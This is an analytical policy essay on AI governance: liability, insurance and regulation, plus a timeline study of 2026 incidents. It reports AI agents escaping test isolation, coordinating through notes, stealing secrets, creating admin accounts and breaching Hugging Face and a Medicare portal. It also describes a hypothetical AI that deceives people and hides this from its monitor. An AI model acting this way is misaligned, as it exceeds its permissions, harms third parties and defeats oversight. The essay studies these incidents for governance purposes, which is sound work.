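At the end of 2026, company frameworks still rely mainly on capability thresholds. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and in September it concluded that Astra had.

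This threshold is closer to consequence than a test score is, because it refers to real critical systems. But testers must decide what "hardened" means. AISI used the word for Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved every time, while Irregular found that the same model didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Each may be right about the networks it tested, and a company could conclude that its own model does or doesn't meet the threshold by choosing an easier or harder network.

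Anthropic's revised policy adds regular Risk Reports, which cover the danger from its models together with the safeguards around them. This is a step towards judging risk as a whole, though outsiders have to evaluate an argument rather than check a number.

The laws tend to define the harm first and then measure the ability to cause it. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must set and publish their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The law's financial limit is a hundredth of the Delphi study's limit for a catastrophe, so a loss of just over $1 billion could count as catastrophic under the law but would be one level lower on the experts' scale.

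The EU uses both approaches. Its code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but to define their risk tiers by capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition. For AI systems more generally, the AI Act puts special duties on uses it lists as high-risk because of their consequences, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety parts of medical devices. Lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

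Current rules depend on measurements of capability, which are getting harder to make. Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through it took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI is planning a new version with stronger isolation and two starting points, one inside the network and one outside. A range that included a working security team would be even more useful, because testers could use it to measure the step in the hospital's calculation that nobody has measured yet.

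## When governance after the harm fails

A security team that fights an intruder and a court that hears the case years later both act after something has gone wrong, but only the security team can try to stop the harm while it is under way. The court can deter later harms by holding somebody liable, and it can establish what went wrong so that others can avoid it.

Governance can stop a harm only if it responds before the intervention window closes. Deterring future harms and learning from past ones can take years, but both require that people survive the harm, notice it and trace it to a person or company that can pay.

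### What slowness defeats

In the drug-cabinet example, the hospital's staff need four hours and have one. Suppose the patient's family sues the agent's developer and wins five years later. The verdict comes far too late for the patient. But the developer knew before it sold the agent that somebody might sue, and it may have put a six-hour hold on deletions for that reason. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that AI companies respond to the liability they expect, so the threat can work before any court has awarded damages. (Tort law is the law under which victims sue whoever harmed them.)

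Delay weakens this threat only a little if the company will still be there to pay. At 5% interest, €1 million due in five years costs about €784,000 today, and a court can make up the difference by adding interest.

Delay does more harm to teaching. If one kind of accident happens six times a year, and investigators need 18 months to find the cause and get a fix adopted, nine more accidents will happen in the meantime. A developer that replaces its model every four months will have replaced it four times by then. Findings about the old model's quirks may be useless, but a finding like the one about Knight Capital's unconnected position limit applies to any model.

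In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Rohde (2026) argues that speed undermines accountability. In his account, most governance assumes that people can anticipate how a system will behave, detect violations, attribute them with reasonable confidence and assign responsibility afterwards. AI agents make thousands of decisions in milliseconds, in sequences no committee could reconstruct. He writes that an investigation that ends in 2027 can't undo what happened in 2025.

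That last point is true of every investigation, including those into plane crashes, which have made flying much safer. It shows that a slow investigation can't stop a harm, but investigations aren't expected to do that. Rohde's point about attribution is more serious. He thinks complex systems mostly fail through drift, in which a thousand defensible decisions add up to a result nobody wanted. A court looking for the negligent act might not find one.

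Rohde also doubts that punishment works on AI systems, which don't feel shame or fear. This matters less than it seems, because courts fine companies, and companies do respond to money. His remedy is a "Governance Twin", a separate system that monitors an agent as it runs, detects drift and gives people a way to intervene. It could help detect harm sooner, though people would still have to decide what to do. Rohde helped propose the idea and doesn't report a test of it.

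### Courts or regulators

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984, set out four factors for choosing between liability and regulation:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, liability lets them choose the precautions.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that can't pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.
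- **Escape from suit.** Liability also deters too little if victims may never sue, for instance because they don't know who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts cost money only when harm occurs, whereas regulators have to inspect the careful and the careless alike.

Knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability, and the other two favour regulation. Shavell thought societies had used both methods fairly sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating major hazards to health and the environment. In his mathematical treatment, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he found that neither method is always better and that using both is generally best.

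By these criteria, harm from a hospital's billing agent can be left mostly to the courts. The developer knows the product, the log records what the agent did, and the company can pay for a batch of wrong invoices. Courts are less suited to a model that could help criminals shut down a power grid. Its developer may still know more than the regulator, but it might be unable to pay for the damage, and the victims might never learn which model the criminals used.

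Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability also discourages developers from looking for harms and disclosing them, because what they find may help somebody sue them. This is a problem for the case for liability, which relies on developers' superior knowledge. He suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or don't hire independent investigators, but doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but by 2026 he considered it urgent to regulate before harm occurs.

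### A harm larger than the company

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

Now suppose that spending on prevention reduces the chance of disaster as follows, with all amounts in billions of dollars:

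| Spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm | Firm's expected liability | Spending plus expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 3.3 | **5.3** | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |

Society does best if the firm spends $2 billion, but the firm itself does best by spending nothing, even if the law is clear, the courts make no mistakes and the managers know the exact risk.

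Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives an example with the same proportions, a company with $100,000 that might cause $1 million of pollution. An essay in Noema explains that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, making it worse costs the company nothing more. The firm in the table would therefore lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one.

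The liability rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose a richer firm, worth $300 billion, faces the same choices. Under strict liability, its cheapest option is to spend $1 billion, for a total expected cost of $2.5 billion. Under negligence, if a court would find it negligent for spending less than $2 billion, it will spend the $2 billion and avoid liability.

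So negligence can produce more care than strict liability when a firm is too small to pay in full. Weil still prefers strict liability for advanced AI, because nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough, and a negligence rule would require only established ones. This is a good reason to doubt that a court could set the right standard. But the $100 billion firm would spend nothing under either rule, since an expected loss of $1 billion is cheaper than spending $2 billion.

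A slow lawsuit can even make such a firm more dangerous. Suppose it still has its $100 billion but has already caused an accident for which a court will eventually order it to pay $200 billion. If it carries on carefully, its shareholders will be left with nothing. If it rushes out a new model that has a 10% chance of earning $300 billion and a 90% chance of losing everything, they have a 10% chance of being left with $200 billion after damages. The gamble loses $60 billion on average, not counting harm to outsiders, but it leaves the shareholders $20 billion better off on average. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection and worries that an AI developer in financial trouble would respond by racing faster.

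One answer is to penalize individuals as well as companies. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) recommends personal liability for executives because lawsuits take years and probably end in fines too small to matter to large AI companies. Shavell adds that the fear of prison may deter people who have too little money at stake.

A government could also charge the firm $10 billion before the release and reduce the charge if the firm spent more on prevention. The firm could afford this, and its cheapest choice would then be to spend $2 billion on prevention, as society wants. But the government would have to know that the chance of disaster was 1%, and even the estimate for a single hospital's network could easily be wrong by a factor of nine.

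### Insurance

Compulsory insurance leaves that estimate to an insurer, which loses money if the estimate is wrong. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends it for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. Under this proposal, which is modeled on the nuclear industry, the developer alone would be liable to outsiders, regardless of fault but only up to a limit. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation.

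In the example, an insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion would charge at least the expected harm, so the firm's costs would match society's and it would spend the right amount. With $400 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, the firm would do best to spend $1 billion, half the right amount but much better than nothing.

No insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 paper on frontier AI, reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to respond to most or all of the AI perils seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as a different case. Insurers also need to see what precautions their customers take. Shavell warns that if insurers can't adjust premiums accordingly, compulsory insurance may make companies less careful, because somebody else will pay for the accident.

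Weil objects to the nuclear model's cap on liability. He argues that engineers know how to run a reactor safely, but nobody knows how to make an AI system safe at any level of capability, so developers and their insurers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself couldn't release its model. This would give insurers much the same power as a licensing authority, and Weil acknowledges that his proposal is a hybrid of liability and regulation.

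### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Because courts can't collect damages after such a disaster, his main proposal is to make companies pay for near misses. When a smaller accident reveals the same danger, a court can add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses.

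He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from both its human supervisors and the AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, who suffer $100,000 of harm each. A court finds that using this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

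Each victim would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

This would be a large change in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. He thinks courts could make the change, but legislatures are more likely to and could act before the first accident.

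If only one in ten equally risky deployments leads to a lawsuit, those responsible for the other nine pay nothing. Shavell's general rule for wrongdoers who sometimes escape liability is to set damages at the harm divided by the chance of catching them. The one award would then have to be $20 billion to average $2 billion across all ten deployments.

Under the same correction, whether the $100 billion firm could pay depends on how often near misses reach a court. Its expected harm is $10 billion. If one release in five produced such a near miss, the award would have to be $50 billion, which the firm could just about afford. If only one in twenty did, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. The remedy works in full only if roughly one release in ten or more produces a near miss that reaches a court.

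Weil concedes that his scheme fails if companies expect few warning shots. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his LessWrong summary of the proposal, adds that companies might eliminate the small failures without reducing the large risk. In the clinical trial, the developer could forbid the system to recruit patients without addressing its tendency to deceive people. The discussion there suggests basing the award on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

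A jury would have to estimate that probability, and reasonable people disagree about how close a near miss came to disaster, as the dispute over the Hugging Face attack shows. Weil fairly replies that regulators need the same estimate before they have seen the system fail.

### Harms without a defendant

Some harms never reach a court because nobody notices them. Shavell gives the example of people who breathe in a carcinogen they can't see or smell, and notes that the state may then be a better enforcer than the victims. A gradual decline in doctors' skill at diagnosis could also go unnoticed.

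In other cases the victims know they have suffered but can't prove who is responsible. Courts have some ways around this. If courts identify the culprit in one case out of four, quadruple damages restore the deterrent, provided the culprit can pay them. If a hospital normally has ten medication injuries a year and has fifteen after it installs an agent, nobody may be able to tell which five the agent caused. A court could make the developer pay a third of each of the fifteen claims, which comes to the cost of five injuries. But that requires a reliable count of injuries from before the hospital installed the agent.

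Negligence is also hard to prove, because most people who understand the models work for the developers or have ties to them. Ramakrishnan would ease the burden of proof when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

In Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University recommends registering AI agents, which would also help investigators find the responsible company. But criminals wouldn't register theirs, and some harms have no plausible defendant. Weil describes a case in which one company publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and a rival American company feels pressure to hurry and causes an accident. No court would hold the first company responsible.

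### Decisions that people can't reverse

Irreversibility gives another reason to act before the harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in a 1974 article on the development of wild land. When people may learn more later, an irreversible decision has an easily overlooked drawback, because they can't use what they learn to change it. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

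Suppose a hospital could dismiss its records clerks and rebuild its systems around an agent, which it could never afford to undo. It would gain €10 million if the agent proved reliable and lose €20 million if it didn't, and the chance that it is reliable is 70%:

0.7 × €10 million − 0.3 × €20 million = €1 million

The project looks worthwhile. But suppose the hospital could first try the agent in one ward for a year, at a cost of €1 million, and find out for certain. It would then go ahead only if the agent was reliable:

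0.7 × €10 million − €1 million = €6 million

Keeping the option open is worth €5 million, although nothing about the agent has changed.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the hospital learns something in the meantime. If it put the project off for a year and learned nothing, it would lose the €1 million and face the same choice again. Wildavsky's trial and error is therefore compatible with Arrow and Fisher, as long as the trials are small enough to reverse.

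Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Patients may die while a regulator studies a drug that could have saved them. Advocates of delay who appeal to option value therefore also have to count the options that delay eliminates.

At a conference that Computer Weekly covered, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI said that companies deciding how closely to monitor an agent should consider together how reversible its actions are, the stakes of the task and the agent's permissions.

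### Extinction and lesser disasters

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. People normally manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. Bostrom argued that this can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn. He added that we can't count on our institutions and habits to manage existential risks, because they developed through experience with dangers that people survived.

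This argument is hard to fault when applied to extinction. It also covers a permanent loss of control to AI systems, in which people might understand their mistake but be unable to correct it. But many people also apply it to disasters that would kill thousands or millions, and there it needs more support, because survivors can investigate what happened, change the law and prevent the next disaster.

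The number of chances to learn matters as well as the size of the disaster. Suppose a fault would cause ten separate accidents costing €1 billion each. If people learn enough from the first to prevent 80% of the rest, the expected loss falls from €10 billion to

€1 billion + 9 × 0.2 × €1 billion = €2.8 billion

If the same fault caused a single €10 billion accident, learning from it would prevent further losses only if the accident could happen again. Trial and error can therefore fail even when the harm is far short of extinction, if it comes all at once. This might happen if thousands of hospitals ran the same model and it failed in all of them on the same day.

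Some disasters would also destroy the institutions that are supposed to respond. Weil mentions harm so disruptive that the legal system stops working. People would survive and could learn from the disaster, but for some time there might be no court to award damages or ministry to write rules.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, helped write a study of AI-enabled terrorist attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In an October 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, he says he hopes the work will either help prevent such an attack or lead to a better-informed discussion afterwards, so that it doesn't happen a second or third time. He describes managing AI risk as making catastrophes rarer and more endurable. Making a catastrophe more endurable is a sensible aim for an attack of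 that size, but not for extinction.

Even with existential risks, people may be able to learn from smaller failures with the same cause. For example, engineers can study an agent that escaped from a test before there is one that nobody can stop. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for an international exchange of reports on near misses and safety failures. But this works only if the smaller failures come first, and a system that can tell when people are watching might not produce any.

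### Waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk regulating too early or waiting too long. If a capability spreads in six months and a good study takes eighteen, a government that insists on the study will regulate at least a year after the capability has spread.

Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised that insistence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argued that a high standard of proof favours risks that are familiar and easy to measure, and that the companies with the most to lose from regulation control much of the evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while their products did harm. They argued that a government that wants evidence-based policy should begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document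 risks, report incidents and give outside researchers access.

This fits with Ramakrishnan's worry. If fear of lawsuits makes companies look less hard for risks, a government that relies on liability and also waits for proof may be waiting for evidence that its own courts discourage companies from finding. Reporting rules are also relatively easy to abandon if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But they don't prevent harm unless someone acts on the reports.

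### Acting on a wrong forecast

Acting early can also harm people. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people, for every 100,000 vaccinated, or more than 400 in all. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. The officials could have stockpiled it and waited to see whether the virus spread. An if-then commitment for AI can likewise separate the decision to prepare a safeguard from the decision to use it.

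Weil cites nuclear power as a warning about long-lasting rules. He writes that the regulations Congress strengthened in 1974 have almost entirely stifled nuclear energy in the United States, although it is much safer than coal or gas. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry. But to the extent that regulatory caution kept coal plants running, it caused deaths.

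How long a mistaken rule lasts can matter more than how likely the mistake is. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of agent will do €50 billion of harm in the next year. A rule would prevent half of it and cost €2 billion a year. The expected benefit is

0.1 × 0.5 × €50 billion = €2.5 billion

so the rule is worth having if it expires after a year. If it would instead stay in force for ten years even though the danger had proved imaginary, its expected cost would be

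0.9 × €20 billion + 0.1 × €2 billion = €18.2 billion

counting only the first year if the danger is real, since the rule would then be worth renewing. An expiry date turns a bad rule into a reasonable one, without any improvement in the forecast.

Waiting for a disaster doesn't guarantee a better rule either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Singapore conference that after an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, the public would demand that governments shut the technology down. People learn from disasters, but while frightened they may ban useful applications along with dangerous ones.

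The remedy therefore depends on which condition is missing:

| Condition | Job that it defeats | Remedy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Response time is longer than the intervention window | Stopping the harm | Automatic limits, delays and restricted access, with liability as a reason to install them |
| Nobody notices the harm | Stopping, deterring and teaching | Monitoring, inspections and compulsory incident reports |
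| Nobody can trace the harm to a person or company | Deterring, and much of teaching | Logs, registration of agents, and multiplied or proportional damages |
| The responsible company can't pay | Deterring | Insurance, charges before release, personal liability for executives, and direct regulation |
| Developers replace models before investigators finish | Teaching, for faults specific to one model | Rules on permissions and limits that apply to any model |
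| The harm comes all at once, with few near misses | Teaching, and deterring through near-miss damages | Testing and licensing before release, and small trials |
| Nobody would be left who could learn or correct the mistake | Deterring and teaching, and stopping once control is lost | Prevention, including limits on building or releasing the system |

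## How quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed and stopped

In 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without authorisation. Companies and governments have since published enough dates to compare response times with the time available to intervene. The table lists five of the incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer's role became public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
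| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's test of a Gemini model | May | September | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | Over 3 months |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days from the end of the attack |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | By 25 September | 5 days at most |

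Anadolu Agency reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) that malicious software from one of the Claude models ran on 15 systems. Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026) that an agent got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run.

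The two cases with the fullest public record involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| **Victim detects it** | About 13 July | Never |
| **OpenAI detects something wrong** | 19 July | By 12 August |
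| **OpenAI traces it to its own agents** | 20 July | By 12 August |
| **OpenAI tells the victim** | 20 July | 10 September |
| **Victim tells the authorities** | By 16 July | 15 September |
| **Fuller account** | Two reports on 26 August | Documents tabled in parliament on 23 November |

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble long before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving notes for one another in May, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around that time.

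On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about odd activity in the research network. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking skills and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service, and the next day responders found somebody had taken control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC.

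Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes three warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They came 46, 14 and 6 days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Somebody had noticed something in each case, and people had weeks to respond, rather than the minutes or hours that arguments about speed usually assume.

Most of the delay therefore counts as "time to decide". The people who saw the notes in May were not the leaders who handled the outage in July, and OpenAI concedes that those leaders didn't understand what the notes meant. Faster detection would have helped little if the alert had still gone to people who thought the test should continue.

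OpenAI's remedies mostly fit this diagnosis. It is writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop a run. It is also building software that ends a test if the staff it pages don't answer within a short time. This automatic limit is useful because the agents would stop, rather than continue, if a tired engineer didn't respond.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company also says it used hindsight from this attack to improve its monitors, so they may do worse against behaviour that looks different. And a page on 10 July would have helped only if whoever received it had decided differently from the staff on call in June.

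### Forty-four hours, then seven days

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 00:50 on Monday they had copied private source code. The company therefore had about 44 hours, nearly all over the weekend, to prevent the copying.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had connected the signals. The company has since arranged for a serious alert to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and one can guess from this that weekend cover had been thin. (19 July and 20 September, the dates of OpenAI's later trouble, were both Sundays. Agents work weekends.)

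Once Hugging Face knew of the attack, it used AI agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, puts the total at 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and dates the attack from 9 July, when the attacking agents began preparing for it. That averages about three actions a minute over four days, so the attack was fast mainly because it never paused. A person could read log entries at that rate, but not for four days, and not while picking them out of everything else on a busy network.

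Hugging Face could stop the attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public notice and contacted the company on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

Two days later an alert led OpenAI to its agents, which had by then started attacking the company's own research systems. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had stolen them. OpenAI learned this seven days after the attack ended and nine days after the agents first got in.

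The answer came so soon partly because of luck. The alert on 19 July concerned the activity inside OpenAI and had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to suspect them. Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, a clue it would presumably have followed up eventually.

### A Sunday afternoon at OpenAI

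On 19 July, for once, the agents really did outrun people who were already responding. OpenAI's log of events gives times to the minute, in UTC:

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Security tool raises the alert | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens, which they use to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of an underlying machine | 3 h 56 min |
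| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

Responders had to act within about 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert to protect the secrets. They took five and a half hours, even though they did not have to detect the problem themselves. That time is understandable for a Sunday, since staff had to work out what an obscure warning meant, connect it to one set of tests among many, and decide to shut those tests down.

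OpenAI's tests had no automatic pause, though one would have suited this case. If the alert had frozen all the tests until somebody reviewed it, a false alarm would have delayed research by a few hours, which OpenAI could make up later. Tests are probably the easiest place to install a sensitive automatic pause, because no patients depend on them.

### Eighty-four days

The agent that got into the Medicare portal while researching medical spending took what it was looking for and finished without being stopped, because nobody knew it was there. The delay is usually given as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, as in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the documents tabled in parliament, puts the access at four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. The usual count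 therefore mixes time zones, and the delay is 83 days when both dates are in Australian time.

OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident, or at least to record it, and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. After the Hugging Face attack, it began a review of billions of test and training runs, in which it found the activity. It then sent an e-mail at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

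Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day, and its security team read the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived. After a weekend, the team confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real, and the agency reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the e-mail. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

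Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also said the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. The government set up a taskforce, and a hearing followed on 6 October.

OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had done so with Hugging Face only three weeks before it recorded the Medicare incident, telling the company on the day OpenAI made the connection and the public a day later, when it still knew rather little.

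OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) referred to a "pre-release model", which the company corrected a week later to an internal prototype. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections aren't evidence of failure as long as the company dates them and doesn't change its claims silently. That seems right. A two-line warning on 12 August, even a partly mistaken one, would have let Services Australia start looking for the flaw a month earlier.

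Machine speed accounted for very little of this delay. The agent needed perhaps an hour, and the people involved then took three months for ordinary office reasons, such as an unfinished report, the wrong inbox and a weekend.

### When the clock starts

Like the EU's code of practice, the frontier AI laws of California and New York set deadlines for reporting incidents. All of them count from the moment the developer knows:

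| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Due date if the clock had started on 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 15 August |
| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 17 August |
| California's frontier AI law | 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury) | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 27 August |

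Measured against these dates, the e-mail of 10 September was 26, 24 and 14 days late, but the comparison is only illustrative because none of these rules clearly applied. New York's isn't yet in force. California's mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a small test file on a statistics server involves none of these. The EU code requires developers to report to European authorities. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, those reports don't go to the public, and the code wouldn't have required developers to notify Australia either.

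When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. Under a five-day deadline, OpenAI's report would have been due on 17 August, 60 days after the agent got in. Cutting the deadline from fifteen days to three would have brought the report forward by twelve days, but the agent went undiscovered for nearly eight weeks.

A deadline that ran from the event itself would be unfair, since nobody can report what they haven't found. Lawmakers could instead require developers to search for incidents. If a company had to review its agents' activity every 30 days and report within five days of finding an incident, the longest delay would be 35 days, provided that the review worked. The rule would also remove the current incentive to search less carefully, which exists because a company that finds fewer incidents faces fewer reporting deadlines.

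It is also not always clear when a company knows something. An OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with July's outage didn't understand what that meant. If a deadline runs from when any employee knows, it could start weeks before anyone with authority is aware of the problem. If it runs from when leaders know, a company can delay it by being badly organised. A rule could avoid this by counting from the first internal alert that a reasonable person would have followed up, though lawyers would argue about how to apply it.

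For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have met even the shortest of these deadlines if the clock started on 20 July.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Attackers were often faster than defenders before anyone had agents like these. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found in "How Low Can You Go?" (2024) that in 2023 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of five days after its patch appeared, compared with 32 days in 2021 and 2022. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that owners fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it examined in firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network during the year. The median fix took 32 days.

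On those figures, a typical owner who does eventually install the patch is exposed for

32 − 5 = 27 days

This comparison is rough because it subtracts an average from a median and the two studies cover different flaws. Both studies also predate the agents of 2026, which have very likely shortened the time attackers need. Services Australia took five days just to confirm that the flaw in its portal was real, even though the people whose agent found it had given a description.

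The more recent OpenAI incident is rather discouraging, because fixing flaws one at a time delayed the agents by only a day or two. After the outage in July, engineers closed the route that the agents had used, brought the rebuilt service back at 01:16 on 6 July and told its manufacturer about the flaw. Agents had found another way out of the service by 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, although testing hadn't resumed until the 7th.

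Some of the flaws were new to everyone, so no patch existed. But on 19 July the agents also used a publicly known flaw on machines that OpenAI hadn't yet updated. A leading AI company with a large security team had fallen behind on routine updates, so a regional hospital is unlikely to do better. The more promising defences don't depend on patching flaws quickly. New flaws in the service would have mattered much less if it had never been connected to the internet, and OpenAI has since removed it from that research environment.

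### Tests with the safeguards off

So far the dates support the view that oversight is too slow. In November, the Breakthrough Journal essay argued for a more reassuring reading of the same incidents. Most of them occurred in tests or training, did little damage and led companies to change what they were doing.

The conditions behind the Hugging Face attack were unusual. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off safeguards to see their full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed among themselves came from that group. When OpenAI repeated such tests with the instructions and software from its public products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall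 by a factor of more than 100.

That is a large reduction, and it supports the idea that a harmful propensity depends heavily on the setting. But the number of break-ins also depends on the number of tasks. If agents broke into something in one of every 1,000 unprotected runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 100,000, and a company whose agents carried out a million such tasks a day would still have ten break-ins daily. Most customers don't ask for anything like a hacking test, so the real number should be far lower, but nobody has published it.

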